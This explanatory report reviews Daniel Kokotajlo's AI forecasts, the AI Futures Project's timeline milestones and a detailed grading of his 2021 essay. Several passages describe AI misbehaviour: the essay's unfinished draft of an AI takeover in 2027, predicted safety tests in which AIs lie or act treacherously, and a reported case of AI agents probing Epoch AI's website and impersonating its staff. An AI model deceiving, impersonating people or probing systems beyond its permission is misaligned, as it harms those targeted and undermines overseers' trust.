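# Daniel Kokotajlo's AI forecasting record and the January 2026 timeline revision

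## Kokotajlo, his forecasts and the terms they use

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI researcher and forecaster who directs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2020 he has published forecasts of when AI will match human ability in every area, a level known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), and of what will follow. His best-known forecasts are an August 2021 essay about the years up to 2026 and *AI 2027*, a longer scenario published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others.

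In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new dates as the early 2030s for AI that can code on its own and 2034 for superintelligence. The dates have since moved earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a 10 November post that he co-wrote, forecasts that AI will probably be able to take over AI research at some point in 2027.

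### Career and departure from OpenAI

Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He was a philosophy student at the time. He says in a short online biography that he left a doctorate in philosophy to work at AI Impacts, a group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, and then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes. In 2022 he joined OpenAI as a governance researcher and worked on scenario planning.

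He resigned in April 2024. Lawfare quoted his public explanation that he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he already had doubts before November 2023, when the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and quickly rehired him. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in that episode, which confirmed Kokotajlo's doubts. When he left, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) reports that about $2 million of equity was at stake. OpenAI later said that it would not strip former employees of equity for refusing to sign. A company spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

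Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay before he had worked at any leading AI company. *AI 2027* came after he had spent about two years at OpenAI, and it lists that experience among the things that informed it. Inside knowledge might therefore help explain a good result for *AI 2027*, but it cannot explain one for the essay.

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel he had promised in his 2021 essay, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its forecasts since 2025 are joint work, mainly with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who ranks near the top of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish separate numbers, and in January 2026 their dates for AGI were about four years apart, so a date attributed only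 to "the AI Futures Project" is ambiguous. The project also advocates for policy. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the November 2026 update uses the project's own forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause.

### The main forecasts

The AI Futures Project keeps a dated index of its posts. Together with his earlier writing, these are the main entries in the public record:

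- November 2020: about a 50% chance that AI brings a "point of no return" by 2030.
- August 2021: *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that runs year by year from 2022 to 2026.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario with separate numerical models of when key abilities arrive.
- December 2025: the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new numerical model with later dates.
- April 2026: the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), with earlier dates.
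- August 2026: *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, with slightly earlier dates and new methods.
- November 2026: *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with dates in 2027.

A further scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), illustrates what the project recommends to US policymakers and is not a prediction.

### Scenarios and probability distributions

These forecasts come in two forms. A scenario forecast is a detailed story of one possible future, written period by period, with each period building on the earlier ones. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They aimed for predictive accuracy, and they describe the result as "one of many possible futures."

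A long chain of claims is almost certain to include a wrong one, even when the forecaster is very good. If each of twenty claims has a 90% chance of coming true provided that the ones before it did, the chance that all twenty come true is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%. *AI 2027* also has two alternative endings, at least one of which must be wrong.

Asking whether a scenario "came true" is therefore not very useful. A grader can count hits and misses, but the count depends on how the grader divides the text into claims, and predictions that were unsurprising at the time, such as that large companies would keep spending on AI, deserve little credit even when correct. The claims also depend on each other. If progress runs a year late, most of the later entries miss their dates, so thirty apparent errors may come from one error about speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) address this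 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by estimating a pace multiplier for the scenario's numerical claims, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed that *AI 2027* depicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Kokotajlo's timelines are usually probability distributions. He spreads 100% of the probability over possible dates, leaving some for "much later or never". Each forecast concerns a single event, so until that event happens, graders can judge the forecast only by how much probability he put on dates that have already passed.

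Suppose forecaster A gave a 40% chance of AGI before 2027 and forecaster B gave 5%. If 2027 begins without AGI, A had put 60% on that outcome and B had put 95%, so the evidence favours B by about 1.6 to 1. This is weak evidence, and anyone who had good reasons to trust A more would hardly need to change their mind. The arrival of AGI will also be a single outcome, which a poor forecaster can predict by luck. Most of the useful checks on a timeline are therefore indirect, such as whether test scores, company revenue and other measurable things moved as the forecaster's reasoning required, or how the forecast compared with what other people were predicting at the time.

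### The milestones

A forecast date for "AGI" means little unless the term is defined. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median estimate was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. In its own forecasts, the project uses a series of narrower milestones, most of which track how far AI has automated the work of building better AI.

The easiest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). AI has reached it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 post had described it more simply as an AI that replaces a project's entire coding staff. AI could meet the later definition while people were still better at some parts of the job, because the company only has to prefer losing its engineers to losing AI for coding.

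The April 2025 models used a somewhat more demanding coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). A summary of *AI 2027* on the 80,000 Hours podcast compares an AI that reaches it to Stockfish, a chess program that clearly beats the best grandmasters, but adds that the margin in coding may be smaller. Because AC is easier to reach, comparing an SC date from early 2025 with a later AC date from 2026 slightly understates how far the forecast has slipped.

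The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. SAR differs from AC mainly in what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI that only codes can run experiments faster, but people still have to decide which ones are worth running.

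The last two milestones cover more than AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. "AGI" in the project's later charts refers to TED-AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines "much better" as a gap between ASI and the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

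Takeoff is the transition from automated coding or AGI to superintelligence, or the time that transition takes. In some of the project's simulations, getting from SAR to ASI takes only months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. The project calls its modeling of the step from research ability to general ability very rough, and Kokotajlo has written that he trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. The dates for TED-AI and ASI are therefore less certain than those for AC.

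### Median, mode and the forecaster's own view

Much of the confusion about Kokotajlo's dates comes from two summary figures, the median and the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. They differ when the distribution has a long tail to the right, as AGI forecasts usually do, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take decades. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2025.

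| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 16% | 28% |
| 2028 | 11% | 39% |
| 2029 | 8% | 47% |
| 2030 | 6% | 53% |
| 2031 | 5% | 58% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 42% | |

The modal year is 2027, because no other single year has as much as 16%. The running total passes 50% in the middle of 2030, so the median is about three years later than the mode. This forecaster could truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and that it will probably not have arrived by the end of that year. A newspaper that quoted "2027" one year and "2030" the next would report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

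The median also moves later even without a change of mind. Suppose two years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 12% assigned to 2025 and 2026 is gone, and the new median is the date that splits the remaining 88% in half. That date falls in the second half of 2031, more than a year later than before, while the modal year is still 2027. A consistent forecaster's median should therefore move somewhat later while AGI has not arrived, and only movement beyond that reflects a change of mind.

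*AI 2027* depicted its authors' modal year. In November 2025, they added a note to the website saying this and that their medians had been somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028.

A forecaster may not fully believe the distribution that a numerical model produces. The project uses the term "all-things-considered forecast" for a person's final distribution after adjusting the model's output. Lifland has published both kinds of forecast. In December 2025, his model run gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

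### The time horizon

Much of the argument over these dates depends on a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and its horizon at an 80% success rate is shorter. METR's simple extrapolation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. The December 2025 model starts from the same trend and estimates when the horizon will be long enough to amount to an Automated Coder, adjusting for changes in computing power, labour and AI's own contribution to research.

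Nobody knows what horizon length corresponds to AC. If the horizon is four hours today and doubles every six months, it reaches a month of full-time work in a little under three years and a year of work in about four and a half, so the choice of threshold alone moves the date by almost two years. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up.

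The figure also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's own set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies. The AC milestone concerns the automation of that internal work, so METR's headline number probably overstates the models' ability for this purpose. By August 2026 the project had added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). It now prefers coding uplift.

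## The 2021 essay compared with what happened

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote the most realistic detailed history of the next five years that he could. He posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion is about AI and its risks, while he was working at the Center on Long-Term Risk. ChatGPT was released more than a year later. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but was not a chatbot.

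### How he wrote it and why it stops at 2026

The essay began as an exercise for a workshop on "vignettes", short concrete stories about the future of AI. Kokotajlo wrote it year by year from 2022 to 2026, and later built *AI 2027* period by period too. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and several times he kept an implausible event because he could think of nothing more plausible. He judged the story against others, and knew of none as detailed that seemed clearly more likely to him. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, and he challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had done better.

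Kokotajlo had several reasons for writing this way. Working out a concrete example can show the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. Most serious discussion of the future was abstract, for example about whether one AI project or many would lead. Fiction writers tend to choose an ending and work backwards from it, whereas he wanted to work forwards in time. The researcher Paul Christiano had written stories about AI going wrong that people found helpful, but they had no dates and hardly any numbers.

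One reader suggested in the comments that the essay's one-year steps may have set its pace, since a writer using two-year steps might tell much the same story over twice as many years. Nobody ran that comparison, so it is hard to know how much of the timing came from evidence and how much from the format.

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached a singularity (runaway technological change), human extinction, utopia or some other ending. He posted the first five years early to get comments that would help him write 2027. In a later note under *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that AI takes over in his draft of 2027. He found takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he never finished the draft. The trends behind the story pointed to a takeover in 2027 and a singularity between 2027 and 2029, which fitted his median of about 2029 at the time. He wanted this on the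 record because he thought many readers who expected AGI to take twenty years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing where it led. The published years could prove accurate even if the unpublished ending is wrong.

Kokotajlo has since judged many of the essay's predictions. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, for the magazine Asterisk. Although Kokotajlo was marking his own work, he conceded several misses outright and tried to explain them.

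### Chatbots, reasoning and agents

In his entry for 2022, Kokotajlo wrote that "GPT-3 is finally obsolete." He predicted that OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have large multimodal models, which learn from images and perhaps video and sound as well as text. The companies would then fine-tune these models, or train them further, for particular uses such as conversation. The chatbots would be "fun to talk to but erratic", and people would pay for them even though intellectuals thought them shallow. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year. In a reply under the essay, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

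In his entry for 2024, Kokotajlo described a way for models to reason. A language model produces text in small pieces, each from a single pass through the network, which he compared to a snap judgment. A model can solve harder problems if it writes out intermediate steps and uses them as input for later passes. He called these steps "notes-to-self", and researchers now call the technique chain of thought. He expected the technique to disappoint because the models would get distracted and drift into gibberish, but this forecast was too pessimistic. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models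 without such reasoning gained 6 points a year.

For 2025 he wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." He expected developers to make models run for longer before answering instead, in what he called bureaucracies. A bureaucracy is a group of model calls with different jobs, where one call can hand work to another and a third can check the result. In his example, a user asks for a USB stick to be bought, and one component interprets the request and calls a "smart buyer" component, which searches the web, compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Developers now call such arrangements agent frameworks or scaffolds.

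Part of this shift is visible in model size. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) lists longer reasoning among several reasons companies shrank their models after 2023. A model that writes ten words of reasoning for every word the user sees has to be fast and cheap to run.

The 2025 passage is probably the best of the technical forecasts, because it predicts a change of direction at a time when the field was making its models larger as fast as it could. It is harder to tell how original the idea was. Collier asked whether anyone was already working on such systems in 2021, and Kokotajlo did not remember. He said he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years."

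Kokotajlo wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Assistants would at last work for serious economic tasks, and start-ups and investment would follow. He and Collier both thought this fitted 2026 well. If anything, the passage understates what AI can do. In his account of 2025, AIs "just aren't smart enough" to produce particularly helpful new ideas, and his account of 2026 includes no AI research. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in the autumn.

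### Training on games

Kokotajlo correctly predicted when assistants would arrive, but not how developers would build them. He expected the breakthrough to come from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. In his scenario for 2025, developers build a language model into a larger system and train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, until it plays as well as human experts. A million people join a Diplomacy website to play with it. In 2026, the developers extend the training to many more games and get general assistants, which can also keep users company in video games.

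An AI learned to play Diplomacy well about three years earlier than the essay predicted. In 2022, Meta anonymously entered a system called Cicero in an online league, where it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Kokotajlo thinks this was "kind of cheating", because human players who knew they faced an AI could probably have exploited it. Cicero did not lead to general agents. As he told Collier, companies instead trained their agents on custom-built mathematics, coding and web research problems.

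He also explained why the gaming companion never became an important product. A model has to process a large amount of visual data to follow a video game, which is very expensive, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. He said he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side.

The data on large models fit his account. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists no game-playing system after AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built for the board game Go and published in 2017. Language models did learn to play games, but as a by-product of general ability. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The test ruled out special training for the game.

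### Model size, training cost and revenue

Kokotajlo predicted that the biggest models in 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. He expected these models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take "a whole year" to train.

Kokotajlo's parameter count for 2023 was too low. His models have half a trillion parameters that year, while Erdil estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, has about 1.8 trillion. Erdil estimates that the following year's models were smaller, with roughly 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He inferred these two figures from the models' speed and price, and he warns that the GPT-4o figure could be wrong by a factor of two. Kokotajlo's numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other, because his models do not grow substantially in 2024 but are "trillions of parameters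 big already" in 2025.

Whether training cost "hundreds of millions" depends on the accounting. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. That hardware was still useful afterwards, so they count only the value it lost during the training run, plus electricity. This comes to $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Estimates based on the price of renting chips are about twice as high on average, but the gap can be much wider. Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training* quotes a rental-price estimate of $192 million for Gemini Ultra from the 2025 AI Index report. None of these figures includes staff costs, which made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail.

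The essay's price for a 2023 training run should be read together with its prediction that the run would take a "whole year." Under the method of Cottier and colleagues, hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a year-long run on $800 million of new hardware would use up more than $200 million. Real runs were shorter, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the longest could reach a full year only around 2029. Costs have risen anyway. A chart that Poleg made from Epoch AI's data shows that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much by July 2026 as in GPT-4's day. On the strictest accounting, Kokotajlo's price for 2023 is about right for 2026.

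He also wrote of 2023: "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so." This was correct. ChatGPT brought in $700 million in 2023, according to New York Times figures quoted by Willison (2024). That is many times GPT-4's $40 million training cost and not far below the purchase price of its hardware. The claim covered only training costs, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly surpasses two billion dollars in annualized revenue* noted that OpenAI was still unprofitable in December 2023 because developing and running its models cost so much.

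### The largest training run

The essay's most exact number is its forecast that the largest training run in 2024 would take "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition). Kokotajlo expected companies to fine-tune their existing models that year and distil them, which means training smaller models to match them, but to build nothing "substantially bigger" than in 2023.

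Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for the largest models. These are some of its figures, in units of 10^25 operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.8 |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | 3.0 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 46 |

At the end of 2024 the largest known training run was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, and its estimated compute exactly matched the essay's figure. The close match is partly luck, because the estimates are rough. Companies seldom publish these numbers, and Epoch AI infers many of them from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average where it could be checked. The forecast is still good. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2020, and the difference between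 those two rates compounds to a factor of more than three over three years.

Kokotajlo's forecast holds for the models that the public had seen by the end of 2024, but it may fail for the runs then in progress. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model above 10^26 operations. Grok-3 was released in February 2025 and was probably in training during 2024, so the largest run under way that year may have been about nine times the size Kokotajlo gave. Collier also objected that companies trained some bigger models in 2024.

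The claim that size would lose its appeal in 2025 fits the period after Grok-3 better than Grok-3 itself. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run, barely above Grok-3. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which also dates from February 2025, though they stressed that they were extremely uncertain. The two sources disagree about which model was the largest, since Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at about a seventh of Grok-3's compute, but both suggest that the largest run grew little for some time after February 2025.

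Kokotajlo also predicted that a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 would cost only ten million in 2025. He expected better training methods and cheaper computing to each cut the cost tenfold. The hardware estimate was a little optimistic. Cottier and colleagues use a long-run rate at which chip performance per dollar rises about fivefold in five years. Epoch AI puts the rate since 2023 at 49% a year, which would give about a sevenfold rise over the same period.

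### Chips and factories

In the essay's 2024 section, Kokotajlo described a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls and tariffs. The controls came earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced on 7 October 2022 that the US would restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the essay's errors. Kokotajlo wrote year by year and left the battle out of 2022 and 2023, so it is fair to call him about two years late, although he gave no starting date and the battle was under way by 2024.

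He added that the battle would not slow hardware progress much overall. This looks right worldwide. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. China is well behind, whatever part the controls played. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

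His forecast for the chip supply was worse. He wrote that the shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry had built "lots of new fabs", or chip factories. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) counts seven fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier pointed out that nearly all the planned factories ran late and that the shortage got worse, especially for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast the industry could build, but thought his wording was too vague to measure the error. Collier also thought Kokotajlo had overrated AI's contribution to chip design.

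For 2026 Kokotajlo wrote, "We're in a new chip shortage." In his story, supply catches up with demand before falling behind again, but supply never actually caught up, so the shortage in 2026 was a continuation of the old one. Slow factories were part of the reason, but the figures for users and revenue below suggest that he also underestimated 2024 demand.

Collier asked whether the factories illustrate a general rule that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thinks it is a myth. He pointed out that he had not predicted robots everywhere and had put self-driving cars further off. The essay covers no physical industry except factories in any detail, so it cannot show whether the rule holds. Other kinds of construction have gone faster. Epoch AI reports that companies can build a gigawatt-scale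 data centre in about two years.

### Propaganda and a divided internet

Kokotajlo devoted much of the essay's sections on 2024 and 2026 to AI propaganda. He extended the idea of A/B testing, in which a website shows different headlines to different visitors and keeps the one that gets more clicks. In his story, language models write many versions of a whole article, and polling shows which version moves readers towards a given opinion. Developers then train the models to produce more of whatever worked. Also in the story, Russia uses language models to produce propaganda cheaply, and political campaigns use the new methods heavily before "Harris' election" (Kamala Harris lost the actual election). Chatbots and news feeds nudge their users towards approved views.

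In the 2021 essay's scenario, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay inside one of them. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network, payment system and news service, all running on out-of-date AI models.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this." He had come to doubt the prediction gradually. When a reader objected in 2021 that culture changes more slowly than the essay described, he conceded that five years might be too short for a complete Christian Coalition internet. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he was a little less worried about propaganda, though he wasn't sure why. In 2025 he half-joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social might still make the prediction come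 true, but noted that many people on the left still used Twitter.

His main explanation is that the politics of technology companies changed. In 2021 many of them seemed to be openly on the left and to use their moderation decisions to influence debate. He expected them to do more of this with AI, and conservatives to build their own services in response. Instead, open partisanship went out of fashion among the companies, and some switched sides and backed Trump. Training a model to persuade is also technically difficult, because a company has to measure whether each person's opinion has moved, which is hard to do quickly enough for reinforcement learning. Collier added that chatbots from different companies, and even different countries, tend to give similar answers to political questions, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

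He still thinks that AI propaganda could be as widespread as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot networks do not publish their results. AI-made content is hard to recognise. In a test described in *Data Insights*, American adults correctly identified images from recent models only 54% of the time, little better than chance. But he also predicted separate internets for the left and the right, which would be easy to see and do not exist.

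### Users and the economy

Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He expected the hype to fade in 2024 because most people who wanted chatbots would already be using them, and he predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would talk to them regularly in 2026. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT alone had an estimated 100 million weekly users by December 2023, and in 2026 Kokotajlo put the number of chatbot users in the billions. Revenue also kept growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

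The day after Kokotajlo published the essay, he learned that the chatbot market was worth about $2 billion a year and that analysts expected it to grow by 30% annually. He added a note predicting faster growth, which turned out to be right. At 30%, the whole market would have reached about $5.7 billion in 2025, less than half of what OpenAI alone was taking in by that August.

Kokotajlo predicted that any effect of AI on GDP would be too small to detect in 2024, and that AI products would not have accelerated world growth by 2026. He cited this to Collier as a sign that he had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread. But the forecast was about growth, and he himself compared AI to the internet, which almost everyone adopted without any acceleration in world GDP. Large numbers of AI users are therefore consistent with his forecast, and he gave Collier no growth figure that contradicts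 it.

### How chatbots describe themselves

The 2026 section ends with what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", a play on Marx. In his scenario, users ask chatbots about their feelings, desires and politics millions of times a day. At first the answers are inconsistent, which embarrasses the companies. When an answer offends people, they share screenshots, the company adjusts the training, and the cycle repeats. He predicted that this process would produce chatbots that describe some things as painful, complain that the system is rigged, and express hope for a utopia shared by humans and AIs. It would not settle on chatbots that deny having feelings, because users find those boring. In the meantime, companies would allow such talk after a disclaimer.

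Kokotajlo calls this forecast partly right and partly wrong. Companies began with chatbots that denied having feelings, but not all of them kept that answer, and by early 2026 they were trying different approaches. Anthropic had written a constitution describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. xAI presented its chatbot Grok as a seeker of truth, and OpenAI presented ChatGPT as more of a tool. None of these chatbots resembles the aggrieved ones in the essay.

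Kokotajlo reversed this forecast in a comment in October 2023. He reasoned that a handful of large companies controlled the best models, so competition would be too weak to stop them from training their chatbots to avoid the subject. He wrote that he could have worked this out in 2021. Events since then have partly favoured his original view over the revised one.

Collier questioned the role Kokotajlo gave to market forces. She thought Anthropic and xAI had acted from conviction, and that ChatGPT was too dominant among ordinary users for a chatbot's personality to matter much commercially. Kokotajlo replied that the market can still reward a choice a company made for other reasons, and that rivals will then copy it. He accepted that he had probably relied on this too heavily.

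They also discussed "spiralism", a trend in mid-2025 in which some users and chatbots drew each other into mystical talk about AI. Kokotajlo saw it as an example of users looking for something other than the official answers. People post such conversations online, and the posts can become training data for later models. He said he had not predicted that loop and should not get the same credit for it.

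### Safety tests with disputed results

For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that safety researchers would question AIs about their intentions and try to trap them with invented situations where an AI could gain by treachery. Some AIs would press a button to "kill all humans" or lie about the dangers of a proposed design. The press would be excited, but hardly anyone would change their mind, because one alarming response proves little if a model can be led to give almost any response. Researchers could just as easily invent situations in which the AIs refused to press the button or explained that Islam is true.

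Collier said that both the tests and the arguments over what they meant had "certainly happened a lot in 2025". Kokotajlo briefly tried his own comparison and mostly got ChatGPT to affirm Islam after a lot of coaxing, though one informal attempt is weak evidence. A commenter had suggested a better test, which is to put as much effort into natural-looking conversations about Islam as researchers put into natural-looking opportunities for treachery, and then see whether the models affirm Islam as often as they act treacherously.

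In the essay, AIs behave treacherously only in games and in situations that researchers have set up. Kokotajlo did not foresee that some of the evidence of treachery would come from outside the laboratory. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. His smaller prediction that at least one popular LessWrong post would turn out in 2025 to be mostly the work of an AI also seems to have failed, since neither he nor Collier could remember a case.

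### Which kinds of claim did well

Kokotajlo did best when he could reason from the technology. Models that predicted text already existed in 2021, so he could ask what developers would do with them next and what that would make possible. He predicted chatbots, then chains of thought, then agents, in the right order and with small errors in timing. He was less accurate about training methods, because several kinds of training can produce the same ability. A developer can build an assistant without teaching it Diplomacy, so it was safer to predict that assistants would exist than to predict how they would learn.

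The propaganda forecast depended on much more than technical progress. Companies, parties and governments had to want these tools, pay for them and avoid a backlash, and the public had to sort itself into separate services. Kokotajlo assumed that the political trends of 2021 would continue for five years. He could forecast technology as a series of steps that each made the next easier, but he had no similar sequence for politics.

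The chip controls and strong AI play in the game Diplomacy came earlier than Kokotajlo expected, while multimodal models and chip factories came later. He underestimated what AI could do and how many people would use it more often than he overestimated them, especially for 2024 and after. The essay therefore gives little support to the suspicion that he habitually expects AI to improve too fast. However, it tests only his forecasts about AI that still needed people to develop it, because he never published the draft in which AI no longer needs them.

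## How graders and the press have scored the 2021 essay

On 24 February 2025, less than six weeks before *AI 2027* came out, Jonny Spicer graded the essay in a LessWrong post, *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far*. He listed everything in the sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024 that he could reasonably turn into a meaningful prediction, then scored each item. Most other verdicts on the essay are only a sentence or two long, so the citable numbers come mainly from his post.

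### The LessWrong grading

Spicer took his two scales from the research firm Arb, which had used them on the predictions of earlier futurists. One scale measures correctness. A prediction gets 0 if it is clearly wrong, 1 if it is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it is clearly right. The other measures how difficult the prediction was when Kokotajlo made it:

- 1: people already generally knew it
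- 2: experts agreed on it
- 3: speculative, but in line with a trend
- 4: ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Arb multiplied the two to get a score out of 10, which it called "smartness". A correct forecast scores 2 if everyone already knew it and 10 if no trend supported it. Any wrong forecast scores 0.

Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring. He relied mostly on intuition and did a quick Google search when he was particularly unsure.

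| Section of the essay | Predictions graded | Fully right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |
| Total line as published | 35 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

A commenter pointed out that the published total line does not add up. Spicer recorded 33 predictions himself, which is the sum of 19, 8 and 6, and an AI model later found two he had missed. He may have added those two to the yearly rows without correcting the totals. On either count, a little over half of the predictions were fully right. This surprised Spicer, because Kokotajlo had described one way things might go rather than listing predictions.

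The share of fully correct predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Spicer expected a decline because later years are harder to foresee, but with so few predictions, some of the decline could be chance. The forecasts of revenue and training compute impressed him most. He thought the worst misses were the claims that hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would ease the chip shortage.

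The average scores were 1.43 out of 2 for correctness and 3.37 out of 10 for smartness. (The yearly rows give a correctness average of about 1.34, so Spicer probably calculated 1.43 from another version of his spreadsheet, which he edited more than once.) He compared these averages with Arb's scores for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, 0.82 and 2.50, but called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. All the predictions Spicer graded came due within three and a half years.

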